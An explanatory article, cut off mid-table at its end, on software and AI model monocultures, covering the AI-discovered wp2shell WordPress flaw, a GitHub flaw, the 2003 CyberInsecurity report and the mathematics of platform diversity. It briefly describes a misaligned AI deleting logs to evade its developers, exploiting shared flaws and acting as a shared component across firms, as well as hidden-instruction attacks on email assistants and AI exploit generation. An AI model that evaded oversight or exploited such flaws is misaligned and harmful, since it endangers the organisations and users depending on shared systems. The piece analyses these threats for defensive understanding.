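# Software and AI model monocultures: when one exploit works everywhere

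## What is a software monoculture, and why might AI make it more dangerous?

A software monoculture exists when most of the computers in a population run the same software, depend on the same online service or use the same AI model. Uniformity makes computers cheaper to manage and easier to learn, but it also gives them the same flaws, so an attacker who can break into one can break into most of the others. The term comes from biology, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Security researchers have debated the danger since *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used the comparison to criticize Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems. AI complicates the debate because AI models can now find such flaws and are themselves becoming widely shared software.

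### One flaw, from discovery to patch

WordPress is free software for building and running websites. It runs about a third of the web, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), and most estimates put the number of installations above 500 million. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, gave the WordPress source code to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an AI model from OpenAI, and told it to find a way into a site without a password. He adapted his instructions from a prompt OpenAI had used to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. He let the model use up to four agents at a time and told it to work for at least six hours.

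In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Kues describes coming back to find that the model had reported a way for an anonymous visitor to read a site's database. (RCE, or remote code execution, lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine.) He wasn't quite convinced, so he set up an ordinary WordPress site on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. The model printed it within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the attack could go further, and about four hours later the model had found a way to take full control of the site. The search used about $25 worth of his subscription.

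A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method or program that uses it. The vulnerability here, which Searchlight Cyber named wp2shell, was a pair of programming errors. WordPress accepts several requests in one bundle, checks them all in a first pass and carries them out in a second. A malformed request could put the two passes out of step, so that WordPress carried out one request based on its check of another. This let an attacker reach the second error, which was in how WordPress queries its database. The exploit was the long series of steps that led from there to an administrator's account. Kues took far longer to understand it than the model had taken to write it.

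He reported the flaw to WordPress. If a criminal had found it first and used it before WordPress could respond, it would have been a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that attackers start using before a patch exists. A *patch* is a correction that a software maker issues and users install. Searchlight Cyber calls wp2shell one of the year's biggest zero-days, but it uses the term loosely, since the first attacks that security companies recorded came after the patch. One of the flaws the company studied earlier in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, fits the definition better, because attackers were already using it two months before the company's researchers found it.

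WordPress released the patch on Friday 17 July 2026. A patch protects the copies that install it, but it also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. WordPress develops its code in public, so the correction was visible about an hour and a half before the release. Patchstack, a security company that runs sensors for attacks on WordPress, recorded the first real attempts roughly 90 minutes after the release. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), from a company that sells a firewall for WordPress, dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt on a database to 13 minutes later. Working exploit code circulated publicly over the weekend. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from a security centre at the University of Texas, reports that on 21 July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added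 both errors to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with one of them.

The exploit worked without a login and without an administrator clicking anything. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, can spread easily under those conditions. The attackers Patchstack describes instead used scanners, which try the same request on one site after another. By the end of July, Wordfence's firewall had blocked over 11 million attempts, more than 741,000 of them from a single internet address.

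Only some WordPress sites were vulnerable. The full exploit worked on versions 6.9 and 7.0, while version 6.8 had only the database error and older versions had neither flaw. In June, *Protect The Shire* (2026), a post on WordPress's own site, had reported that over half of all WordPress sites moved to version 7.0 within two weeks, which means that owners who updated promptly had installed the flaw. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* gives a much lower figure. Of about 316,500 sites that display their version publicly, 14% ran 7.0 and 31% ran either 6.9 or 7.0. Those sites may not be typical, and the two counts differ too much to reconcile from outside. Both help estimate the *susceptible fraction*, the share of all systems on which a given exploit works. Even if a product runs on a third of the web, a single exploit against it may work on a much smaller share.

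The outcome was milder than one might expect from the number of attacks. WordPress forced the update onto sites wherever it could, and Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports no surge in compromised sites or calls for help. Wordfence credits the forced update, hosting companies' filters, and the discovery of the flaw only two major releases after it entered the code. Some break-ins still succeeded. The security company watchTowr counted more than 100 rogue administrator accounts on decoy sites it runs to attract attackers.

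### Copies and services

A software monoculture is an environment where "the predominance of systems run apparently identical software components for some or all services", as Schneider (2008) puts it in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gave this standard definition after a workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. An environment can be a monoculture even if a few of its machines run different software. The definition also applies to individual components. Two offices with different operating systems may still run the same web browser, and a flaw in that browser can affect both.

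The definition leaves out how many running copies there are and who controls them, which matters a great deal when a flaw comes to light. WordPress is a *replicated component*, meaning software of which each user runs a separate copy. So are operating systems and code libraries (ready-made pieces of program that developers build into their own). Each copy has to be patched separately, either by a person or by an automatic process that someone has switched on. The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned staff that sites in two of the university's own hosting environments would not update automatically. Universities also have many websites left running by departed students or after conferences ended, and the forgotten ones don't get patched.

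A *shared service* is one running system that many users depend on, such as a cloud login service. Its operator can patch it once for everybody, but a single break-in can also put all of those users at risk.

A flaw in GitHub's software in March 2026 allows an unusually clean comparison because it affected both a shared service and copies that customers run themselves. GitHub stores program code for more than 150 million developers. Most use the shared service, github.com, but GitHub also sells the software as Enterprise Server, which organisations install on their own machines. Researchers at the security company Wiz, using AI tools to analyse the compiled programs, found that anyone allowed to upload code could use a single command to take control of the server receiving it. They reported the flaw on 4 March. According to GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline*, the company confirmed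 it and repaired github.com in less than two hours; Wiz's *Securing GitHub* gives the looser figure of six. Users of github.com didn't have to do anything. GitHub could also search its own records for traces of the exploit, and found only the researchers' tests.

Enterprise Server customers got their patch on 10 March and had to install it themselves. Seven weeks later, 88% of their servers were still vulnerable, according to Wiz's data.

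So the shared service was far quicker to repair, but a break-in there could also expose far more code. An intruder on an Enterprise Server gets one organisation's code, and needs an account on that server first. Anyone can open an account on github.com, and each of the two storage machines that the Wiz researchers reached there held entries for millions of code repositories belonging to other people and companies. The researchers did not open the repositories, but a thief could have. GitHub's two-hour repair also began with an honest report. If an attacker had found the flaw first, GitHub could have started the repair only after noticing that something was wrong.

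In practice the two forms mix. WordPress sites run separate copies of the software, but WordPress VIP (2026), a hosting service, rolled out the July patch to all its customers' sites and told them they didn't need to do anything. Such central control can also help an attacker. Schneider gives the example of a virtual machine manager, the software that lets one physical computer host many separate servers. Whoever takes over that program controls every server running on it. WordPress's forced update also went through a shared service, and a service that can change the code on millions of sites would be very valuable to an intruder.

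### Where AI models fit

The AI models behind today's chatbots and agents consist mainly of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Such a model is a replicated component. Its developer can release an improved version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, and users will have altered many of them. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A hosted model is a shared service, so its developer can correct it for every customer at once, but a single flaw also exposes them all.

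An AI model can also misbehave on certain inputs when no line of its code is faulty, whereas an ordinary program fails because of a mistake that a programmer can usually find in the code. For example, an AI assistant that reads a user's email might mistake a sentence hidden in a message for an instruction and act on it. If the same sentence works on every assistant that uses the model, it is an exploit for all of them.

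Brand names are a poor guide to how many different models are in use. Products with different names and prices may belong to one *model family*, a group of AI models that descend from the same trained weights or from the same developer's training process. *Distillation*, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, makes relationships between models even harder to trace. The new model has its own weights and often a different developer, but it has learned to imitate the old one and may have picked up weaknesses along with skills. Experiments are needed to determine how much it has picked up.

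A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a model is misaligned if it deletes the record of its own actions to keep its developers from stopping it, but not if it deletes a file by mistake. The wp2shell story did not involve misalignment. The model did what Kues asked, and Kues had a good purpose.

That story does show why people worry about the combination. Brokers pay around $500,000 for an exploit like the one Kues got for $25. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the $500,000 is what a buyer will pay, while the $25 leaves out Kues's skill and all the failed searches, his or other people's. Still, if exploits against widely shared software become cheap, many more parties can afford them, and a misaligned AI with access to a computer might not need any funding to find them. A misaligned AI could also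 be the shared component itself. If one hosted model works inside thousands of companies and turns out to be misaligned, the flaw they share is the model's own goals, and the model already has whatever access those companies have given it.

### The argument as a chain

The worry about AI and monoculture comes down to four claims.

1. Systems across society share flaws, because they run the same components, depend on the same services or use related AI models.
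2. A misaligned AI could find such a flaw and use it.
3. Defenders could not close the flaw in time.
4. The access that the AI gained would matter on the scale of society.

The conclusion needs all four claims to be true, so it is weaker than it may sound to someone who finds each one plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the first claim an 80% chance of being true, and gives each later claim the same chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Strong support for one claim, such as a long list of flaws in popular software, cannot make up for weak support for a later one, so each claim has to be tested separately.

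Each can also fail for a different reason. The first fails when systems run software with the same name but don't share the flaw, as with the WordPress sites on older versions. The second could fail because finding serious vulnerabilities, which AI models can clearly do, is only part of the work. Kues chose the target, wrote the instructions and checked the result, and a misaligned AI would have to do all of that while its developers were watching for it. The third depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster, and AI can help both. The model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's makers first, and an operator that can force an update can patch most of the vulnerable systems in days.

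The fourth claim gets the least attention, perhaps because compromising a very large number of machines already sounds catastrophic. Whether it would be depends on which machines are compromised. Administrator rights on a hundred million blogs and small shops would do a great deal of harm to their owners and customers, but would not by themselves give an intruder control of a power station or a bank's payment system. An organisation that loses its computers may also have backups or staff who can do the work by hand.

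## What did the first warnings about operating-system monopolies argue?

*CyberInsecurity*, published on 24 September 2003, mainly argues that systems across society share flaws. Its seven authors were well-known security specialists, including Dan Geer, chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The idea was older. Schneier told Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, that researchers had made the same point when the Morris worm hit the Internet in 1988. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley had proposed deliberately making computers differ from one another. Geer and colleagues applied the idea to one company and asked governments to act. They collected no data of their own, relying instead on reasoning and on figures from market researchers, the press and Microsoft.

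### Why spare machines don't help

The argument starts from society's dependence on networked computers. Electric power, banking, air traffic control and the emergency services all need them, so an attack on enough computers harms everyone. Most new computers were going to homes and offices, where owners had little skill in security. Each year's machines were also more powerful than the last, which gave attackers who took them over more computing power to use.

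Geer and colleagues described two ways an attack could threaten a whole society. It could hit a target that is unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control or the computer that handles emergency calls. A country knows which systems these are and can concentrate its experts on protecting them, and the authors thought that advanced countries had largely done so. An attack could also cascade from one ordinary machine to the next, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had done. Those worms spread fast because the next computer nearly always had the same flaw. No country can assign experts to protect every home computer, so the authors concentrated on cascades.

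John Carroll, a software engineer who wrote a three-part rebuttal, doubted that cascades would reach anything vital. In the second part, he argued that utilities are very conservative buyers and would not run a nuclear power plant on a mass-market system. He may be right about nuclear plants, but many important organisations ran Windows. Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines in 2003, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

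The usual protection against failure is a spare. Suppose a server breaks down at random on one day in a hundred. If a second server breaks down independently at the same rate, both will be down on only one day in 10,000. But if both have the same flaw, an attacker with a working exploit can take down both, and adding more servers with that flaw doesn't help. The failure of several supposedly separate systems from the same cause is called a *common-mode failure*, and the authors recommend diversity to protect against it. This argument is the soundest part of their case, and it doesn't depend on any figure about Microsoft.

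### Lock-in, complexity and missing patches

Two market figures support the claim that nearly all desktop computers were alike. The market-research firm IDC put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and the online researcher OneStat.com put its worldwide share above 97%. Neither figure measures how many machines a single exploit could hit. Ward (2003) pointed out in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* that Microsoft didn't have even a majority of the server market, and the authors declined to discuss servers when they presented their work to reporters. Windows also came in several versions. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray found in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* that Windows XP shared many flaws with Windows 98, but that most of XP's flaws were its own. A typical Windows exploit could therefore hit well under 97% of machines.

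Geer and colleagues blame the uniformity on *lock-in*, the costs that keep customers from leaving a supplier. They argue that Microsoft tied its applications to Windows through interfaces so complicated and badly documented that competitors could not connect to them. A company whose files are all in Microsoft Office formats can't easily give up Office, and anyone who exchanges files with that company has a reason to buy Office too. Their main example is the web browser. Microsoft embedded Internet Explorer deep in Windows, whereas Apple built Safari from a library that a programmer could easily replace. They conclude that Microsoft had no technical need for the tight connection and made it to keep competitors out. They also argue that the tight connection is bad for security, because programmers take less care over a component that will only exchange data with the company's own products.

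Carroll (2003) gives a different explanation in the first part of his rebuttal, *CCIA Microsoft report*. Developers write for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most programs, so a small lead grows into dominance without any trick by the supplier. In the second part, he adds that Linux programs don't run on a Mac either. Geer himself later gave more weight to this kind of explanation of dominance. In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) say concentration often results from many small, free choices, though they also blame companies that absorb their competitors.

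Buyers' accounts support Carroll, at least for large companies. After Slammer, Continental's director of information security considered moving some systems off Windows, but he told eWeek that each additional environment would have needed its own specialist staff. Lock-in may have raised the cost of leaving Windows, but a second system would have been expensive even with fully open interfaces.

The authors next argue that a program too complex for anyone to fully understand is hard to defend, because a defender has to block every way in and an attacker needs only one. They add that beyond some level of complexity, each repair tends to introduce a new flaw, and that Windows had passed that level, though they had no measurement of where it lies. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites a more hopeful case, a study of the free operating system OpenBSD over seven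 and a half years and 15 releases. Reports of flaws dating from its original code fell significantly over that time, although the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

Many patches also went uninstalled. Microsoft had issued 39 by 16 September 2003, slightly more than one a week. Geer and colleagues write that many ordinary users lacked the knowledge or interest to keep up, while operators of critical systems feared that a bad patch could stop a system that had to keep running. Slammer used a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months. These delays matter to the argument because a shared flaw is far less dangerous if everyone repairs it within a day. WordPress's forced update in 2026 shows that a supplier can now patch many ordinary users' software without their help, but operators of critical systems still have good reasons to wait.

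### From code size to "15-35x"

Without counting actual flaws, Geer and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's operating systems should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as their competitors. They started with an estimate that Microsoft's systems contained four to six times as much code, then applied a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size. This made Microsoft's systems 16 to 36 times as complex, which they rounded to 15 to 35. They then assumed that flaws increase in proportion to complexity, and called the result the "default assumption".

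Some of the arithmetic around this number is wrong. The paper puts the growth of Windows NT's code at 35% a year, which fits the 34% that Microsoft's Nathan Myhrvold gave in The Register's *MS research chief holds court in London* (1998), and squaring that growth does give about 80%. But it also says that Internet Explorer's code grew by 220% a year and its complexity by 380%. Code that grows by 220% becomes 3.2 times as large, and the square of 3.2 is about 10.2, so complexity would grow by more than 900%. The 380% figure would be about right if the code had grown *to* 220% of its earlier size. The paper also says that the computing power on the Internet rises 2.7-fold a year, "or doubles every 10 months", but 2.7-fold growth means doubling in a little over eight months.

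The estimate of code size is a bigger problem. *Counting Source Lines of Code (SLOC)* reports over 30 million lines, close to the size of Windows 2000, in Red Hat Linux 7.1, a packaged version of Linux from 2001. The Red Hat package includes applications as well as the core system, so a narrower count would favour the authors' ratio. The ratio depends on what counts as part of the operating system.

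Researchers at Colorado State University later counted known flaws. The table combines the early-2005 figures from Alhazmi and colleagues with an update from Colorado State University (2006).

| System | Lines of code (millions) | Known flaws, early 2005 | Known flaws, June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 15 | 50 | not given |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 179 | not given |
| Windows 2000 | 35 | 170 | 250 |
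| Windows XP | 40 | 88 | 173 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 118 | 117 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 30 | 164 | not given |

In early 2005 Windows 2000 and Red Hat 7.1 had almost the same number of known flaws. Windows NT had more than three times as many as Windows 95, though the two had nearly the same amount of code. Alhazmi and colleagues suggest that NT had more because it was built for servers, so more of its code dealt with outside connections and testers examined it more thoroughly.

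These counts include only known flaws, and the researchers warn against using them alone to compare Windows with Linux, because undiscovered flaws are a large part of the risk. But even if nobody ever found another flaw in Red Hat 7.1, Windows 2000 would have needed at least 2,460 flaws to have 15 times as many. That is almost ten times the number known in Windows 2000 in 2006. People also search hardest for flaws in popular systems, which should have raised the Windows counts.

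Later research also gives the square rule little support. Shin and Williams (2008), in *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, compared nine measures of complexity with security problems in one part of the Mozilla browser, and the strongest correlation was only 0.30. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a correlation of 0.8 between the code added in four releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the number of flaws introduced. Because this is a rank correlation over four data points, it suggests that bigger releases brought more flaws but can't show whether flaws rose in proportion to the added code or to its square.

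The argument about monoculture does not depend on the number. A worm needs only one flaw that most machines share, so it matters much less whether the supplier's code contains a hundred others. Besides, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos estimate that fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

### The 50% rule and open interfaces

The report's best-known proposal is that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. Geer and colleagues give no calculation for this figure, and Geer did not attempt one about market share until 2005. They claim that the rule "would moot monoculture risk", which is too strong. An exploit that disabled half of a country's hospitals at once would still be a disaster. An industry could also obey the rule with half its companies entirely on Windows and the other half entirely on Linux, and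 an attacker who broke into any one company could still move through all of that company's computers.

A cap would be difficult to enforce too. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* asked whether a government would have to install second-best software once the best had reached its limit, and noted that an administrator with two systems might have to test and install twice as many patches. Carroll objected that a cap on industries and governments does nothing for a family with one computer, even though the authors write that risk is growing mainly among unskilled users.

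To reduce lock-in, *CyberInsecurity* also proposed that governments make Microsoft publish the specifications of its main interfaces and offer Office and other applications on many operating systems. One version of the proposal would have barred Microsoft from releasing each new Office for Windows until equally good Linux and Mac editions were ready. The paper opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies, and preferred breaking up Office into separate products. It also argued that users should be able to sue when security flaws harmed them.

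Open interfaces would make it easier to leave Windows, but they would not make all software diverse. Carroll observes that a flawed program written in Java, a language designed to run on any system, has the same flaw on every system. Likewise, if Microsoft had sold Office for Windows, Linux and the Mac, customers on all three might have shared the flaws in its common code. Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, told Fisher that problems in TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the Internet, affect every connected computer, yet people had not stopped using it. A public standard lets several companies write their own programs for it, each with its own mistakes, but a mistake in the standard itself can affect them all.

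### The publisher and Geer's dismissal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group, published the report. Its members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, and it had supported the American and European antitrust investigations of Microsoft. It also wrote the introduction, which accuses Microsoft of making its software complex to shut out competitors illegally. Route Fifty attributed the association's accusation to the report as a whole.

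Geer said that nobody had paid for the work. The association's president, Edward Black, said in Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) that the authors had written the report on their own and then asked his group for help with publicity. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* nevertheless describes it as commissioned by the association. Americans for Technology Leadership, which called the report a "shameless" campaign on behalf of a few large companies, also had an interest in the dispute, since Microsoft was one of its founding members.

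@stake counted Microsoft among its clients. When Geer presented the report to journalists on Wednesday 24 September, he named his employer but said the opinions were his own. On Thursday @stake announced that he no longer worked there, and gave Tuesday as his last day. An unnamed official told Computerworld that the reason was ethics and respect for clients, not the report's content. @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had played any part in his departure. Geer doubted that anyone would ever find out. He told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that a powerful company may not need to pick up the phone. He had earlier asked nine academics to sign the report. He said they all declined because signing was too risky for their position, but one of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he had other reasons.

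None of this settles whether the report was right. Wysopal defended his company's decision but agreed that diversity is part of good security. The passages on lock-in and the remedies warrant more caution, because they would have helped the association's members most directly.

### Beyond Microsoft

Geer and colleagues write in their closing remarks that their comments are specific to Microsoft but would apply to any company with similar dominance, and they name IBM and AT&T as earlier cases. Perry Metzger, one of the seven co-authors, told reporters that the problem would be the same if every machine ran Apple's Mac OS X. According to Ward, Schneier went further and said he put none of the blame on Microsoft. That seems to conflict with the paper he had signed, which presents lock-in as a deliberate plan by Microsoft.

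The account of Microsoft's interfaces, the estimate of its code and the demands about Office apply only to Microsoft. The cap and the reasoning about cascades, spare machines and unpatched copies would apply to any operating system with the same share, regardless of who made it or how well it was made.

Little changed in the short run. Ten days after the report appeared, members of the US House of Representatives questioned the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. Three years later, eWeek reported that the department still used Windows, which still had 97% of the desktop market.

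By 2020 Geer, Eric Jardine and Éireann Leverett had extended the argument to cloud services, social networks and other widely shared platforms. They also conceded that a small organisation is often safer with a large provider than on its own, because the provider employs specialists and sees attacks on many customers. The 2003 report had left out this advantage. But a large provider also attracts more attacks. Even if each attempt has a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with every attempt.

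## How does uniformity multiply the effect of one exploit?

An example shows what the 50% cap proposed in 2003 would achieve. Suppose a country's computers are divided equally among *k* platforms, meaning replicated components such as operating systems, and each computer runs exactly one. For each platform, an attacker has an independent 10% chance (*p* = 0.1) of holding a usable exploit. An exploit compromises every computer on its platform and none on the others.

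### One platform or four

The attacker compromises 10% of the computers on average, whatever the number of platforms *k*. With one platform, the attacker has a 10% chance of compromising every computer and otherwise compromises none. With four, each platform runs on a quarter of the computers and has a 10% chance of being compromised, so the expected share is 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10%.

The spread of outcomes around that average does change. The chance that all four platforms fall is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The chance that none falls is 0.9⁴, about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one does. The chance that exactly one falls is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, about 29%. Subtracting that from the 34% leaves about a 5% chance of losing two or more platforms, and therefore at least half of all computers.

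| Platforms | Average share compromised | Chance that everything falls | Chance that at least half falls | Chance that something falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 5.2% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.16% | 65% |

The row for two platforms describes a country that just meets the 50% cap. Total loss is a tenth as likely as in a monoculture, but losing at least half is almost twice as likely, because breaking either platform is enough.

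Diversity therefore helps against an attacker who needs to break into most of the systems, but hurts against one who needs to break into only one. Someone who wants to stop every hospital in a country at once would much rather they all ran one platform than four. But a spy who can read a ministry's shared files from any one of its computers would prefer four platforms, because a flaw in any of them is enough. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, made a version of this argument about single break-ins in a 2004 debate with Geer, according to Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*.

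The constant average is reassuring only if harm rises in proportion to the number of computers lost. If harm instead rises with the square of that number, losing twice as many computers does four times the damage. Counting total loss as 1, the average harm is then 0.1 with one platform and 0.0325 with four, about a third as much. Harm may well grow this way when repair staff are scarce, since each broken machine waits longer if thousands of others broke on the same day. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* reaches a similar result for companies. In insurance and investment, spreading risks leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. Uniform software raises the expected loss itself, so even a company indifferent to risk gains from some variety. In the case of the spy in the ministry, harm rises more slowly than the number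 of computers lost, because losing the first one does most of the damage.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much money a firm should hold in reserve for each AI agent it runs, meant to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. For a single agent, the estimate is $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it drops to $153 each, because bad outcomes for some coincide with good ones for others. If all 256 run on the same base model, it drops only to $782 each, and a larger fleet doesn't reduce it much further. The size of the gap depends on how strongly the modelled failures are correlated.

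The worked example also assumes that all platforms are equally secure. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated a company network of 2,003 computers in which some platforms were less secure than others. An attacker broke in from outside and moved from machine to machine. When every computer ran an operating system with a 20% chance of being vulnerable, the attacker compromised about 37% of the applications on the network. When about half the computers ran a second operating system with a 40% chance, the share rose to 45%. Adding a safer browser to a network that had used a riskier one slightly reduced the share, from 41% to 39%. In both cases, the attacker's share on the mixed network was between the shares on the two uniform networks.

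So a company that only wants to minimize its average loss should put every machine on the safest platform. The reason to add a second, weaker platform is to reduce the chance of losing everything. In the worked example, raising one of the four platforms from a 10% to a 30% chance of being compromised raises the average loss to 15%, but the chance of losing everything is still only 3 in 10,000.

Independence is the assumption more likely to fail, since programmers who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. If one exploit works on all four platforms, the attacker is in the same position as in a monoculture.

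### What it costs to reach everyone

An attacker who can pay for exploits doesn't have to rely on luck. Suppose a working exploit for any platform costs *c*. Reaching everyone then costs *c* in a monoculture and *kc* with *k* platforms. If computers are split equally among four platforms, reaching half of them costs 2*c*.

The extra cost of needing a separate exploit for each platform can make an attack unprofitable. If access to all the computers is worth $300,000 to a criminal and an exploit costs $100,000, attacking a monoculture earns $200,000. If the same computers are split evenly among four platforms, each $100,000 exploit gives access worth only $75,000, so a purely commercial attacker would look for another target.

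If the cost of an exploit falls tenfold, to $10,000, exploits for all four platforms together cost $40,000, less than one did before, and the criminal makes $260,000. The fall in *c* more than offsets the added cost of attacking four platforms instead of one. It would take ten equally common platforms to bring the cost of reaching everyone back to $100,000, and few kinds of software have ten suppliers that customers would accept.

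Cheaper exploits also raise *p*, because an attacker with a fixed budget can afford to search more. Four platforms would still protect fairly well against total loss, since *p* would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.56 before losing all four became as likely as losing the original monoculture was. But a modest improvement in attackers' abilities could cancel the protection against losing at least half the computers. Once *p* passes about 0.14, that loss is more likely with four platforms than it was with one at *p* = 0.1.

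Real platforms don't all cost the same to attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites prices that the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered in 2024: $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-day, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. At those prices, a buyer of exploits for both kinds of phone would have paid up to $12 million. These prices don't measure *c* directly, because the buyer is also paying for secrecy and reliability, and often for several vulnerabilities chained together.

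It's hard to say how far *c* has fallen, because it depends on the task. At the cheap end, *FORGE* (2026) describes an AI system called CVE-GENIE, which reproduced 51% of 841 publicly known flaws at $2.77 per flaw. Known flaws are much easier than new ones because someone has already found and described them. CVE-GENIE also needed the original vulnerable program, and in 110 cases it failed because it couldn't set that program up. Pesoli and colleagues warn that cheap reports of possible flaws don't mean that a full exploit chain will soon cost only as much as running the model. The search that found wp2shell for $25 shows that *c* can fall enormously for some targets, but a WordPress site is easier to attack than a new iPhone.

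The formula *kc* also assumes that an attacker must start again on each new platform, which is not true when the platforms are variations on one program. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave AI agents a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. He set up six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as writing a file or connecting back to the attacker's server. The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits from the one flaw. Agents using GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and those using Opus 4.5 solved four. A company that runs the same program with different protections on different machines may therefore look much less diverse to an attacker than its list of configurations suggests.

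### A foothold in a company of 5,000

The 34% chance that at least one of four platforms falls comes from a general formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Geer applied the same formula to a company's employees in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (December 2005). Let *x* be the chance that any one employee's computer becomes infected over some period, and *y* the number of employees. Each computer has a 1 − *x* chance of staying clean, so the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − *x*)^*y*, and the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*.

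Geer then asked how small *x* must be to keep the company's risk at 50%. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 gives *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). For 5,000 employees, that is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000, it is about 1 in 144,000. He applied these odds to an Internet of 25 million sites, with each employee visiting one at random. About 3,400 infected sites anywhere in the world would give the smaller company an even chance of an infection, and about 175 would do the same for the larger one.

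The formula shows how quickly small individual risks add up, but it does not include uniformity. A company with 5,000 different computers would have the same chance of at least one infection if each computer had the same *x*. The effect of the monoculture depends on a separate assumption, that one infection spreads to every machine in the company. Geer mentions this assumption and notes that people call the inside of such a network "soft" and "chewy".

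If the company instead divided its 5,000 employees equally between four platforms, and an infection could spread only to computers on the same platform, the chance of at least one infection would still be 50%. But each group of 1,250 would have only a 16% chance of an infection, so the company would lose 16% of its computers on average instead of 50%, and the chance of losing all of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. The average falls, unlike in the first example, because the split gives the attacker no extra attempts and each infection reaches fewer machines.

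Geer's formula also treats the employees' risks as independent, which fits a monoculture badly. If everyone runs the same software, an exploit that works on one computer works on nearly all of them, and when no exploit exists, nobody is at risk from one. If attackers have a usable exploit in only 10% of the periods in question, the company's chance of an infection through that software can't exceed 10%, however many people it employs. Geer's even odds apply when employees' risks are independent, for example when people visit different sites and some open attachments that others would delete.

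### When a worm takes off

So far an exploit has either reached everyone on a platform or stopped at once. A worm has to find its victims one by one, while their owners clean up behind it. A standard equation from the study of epidemics describes this race:

*di/dt = βi(s − i) − γi*

Here *i* is the share of all computers that are infected, *di/dt* is how fast that share changes, and *s* is the susceptible fraction. The contact rate *β* is the number of randomly chosen computers that each infected one tries to infect per hour. Of those, a fraction *s* − *i* are vulnerable and not yet infected, so the first term gives the rate of new infections. Owners clean infected computers at the clean-up rate *γ*, and the second term subtracts the computers they clean.

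At the start of an outbreak *i* is tiny, so *s* − *i* is almost equal to *s* and the equation becomes *di/dt* ≈ (*βs* − *γ*)*i*. The infected share grows if *βs* > *γ*, or equivalently *βs/γ* > 1. Otherwise the worm dies out. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White studied computer viruses as epidemics and showed that contact and cure rates set such a threshold.

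Suppose an infected computer tries to infect two others per hour (*β* = 2 per hour) and stays infected for two hours on average (*γ* = 0.5 per hour). It then tries four others on average while infected. If a quarter of all computers are vulnerable, it infects one other on average, which is just enough for the worm to replace itself. The threshold is therefore *s* = *γ/β* = 0.25.

| Susceptible fraction | *βs/γ* | What happens at first | Infected share in the long run |
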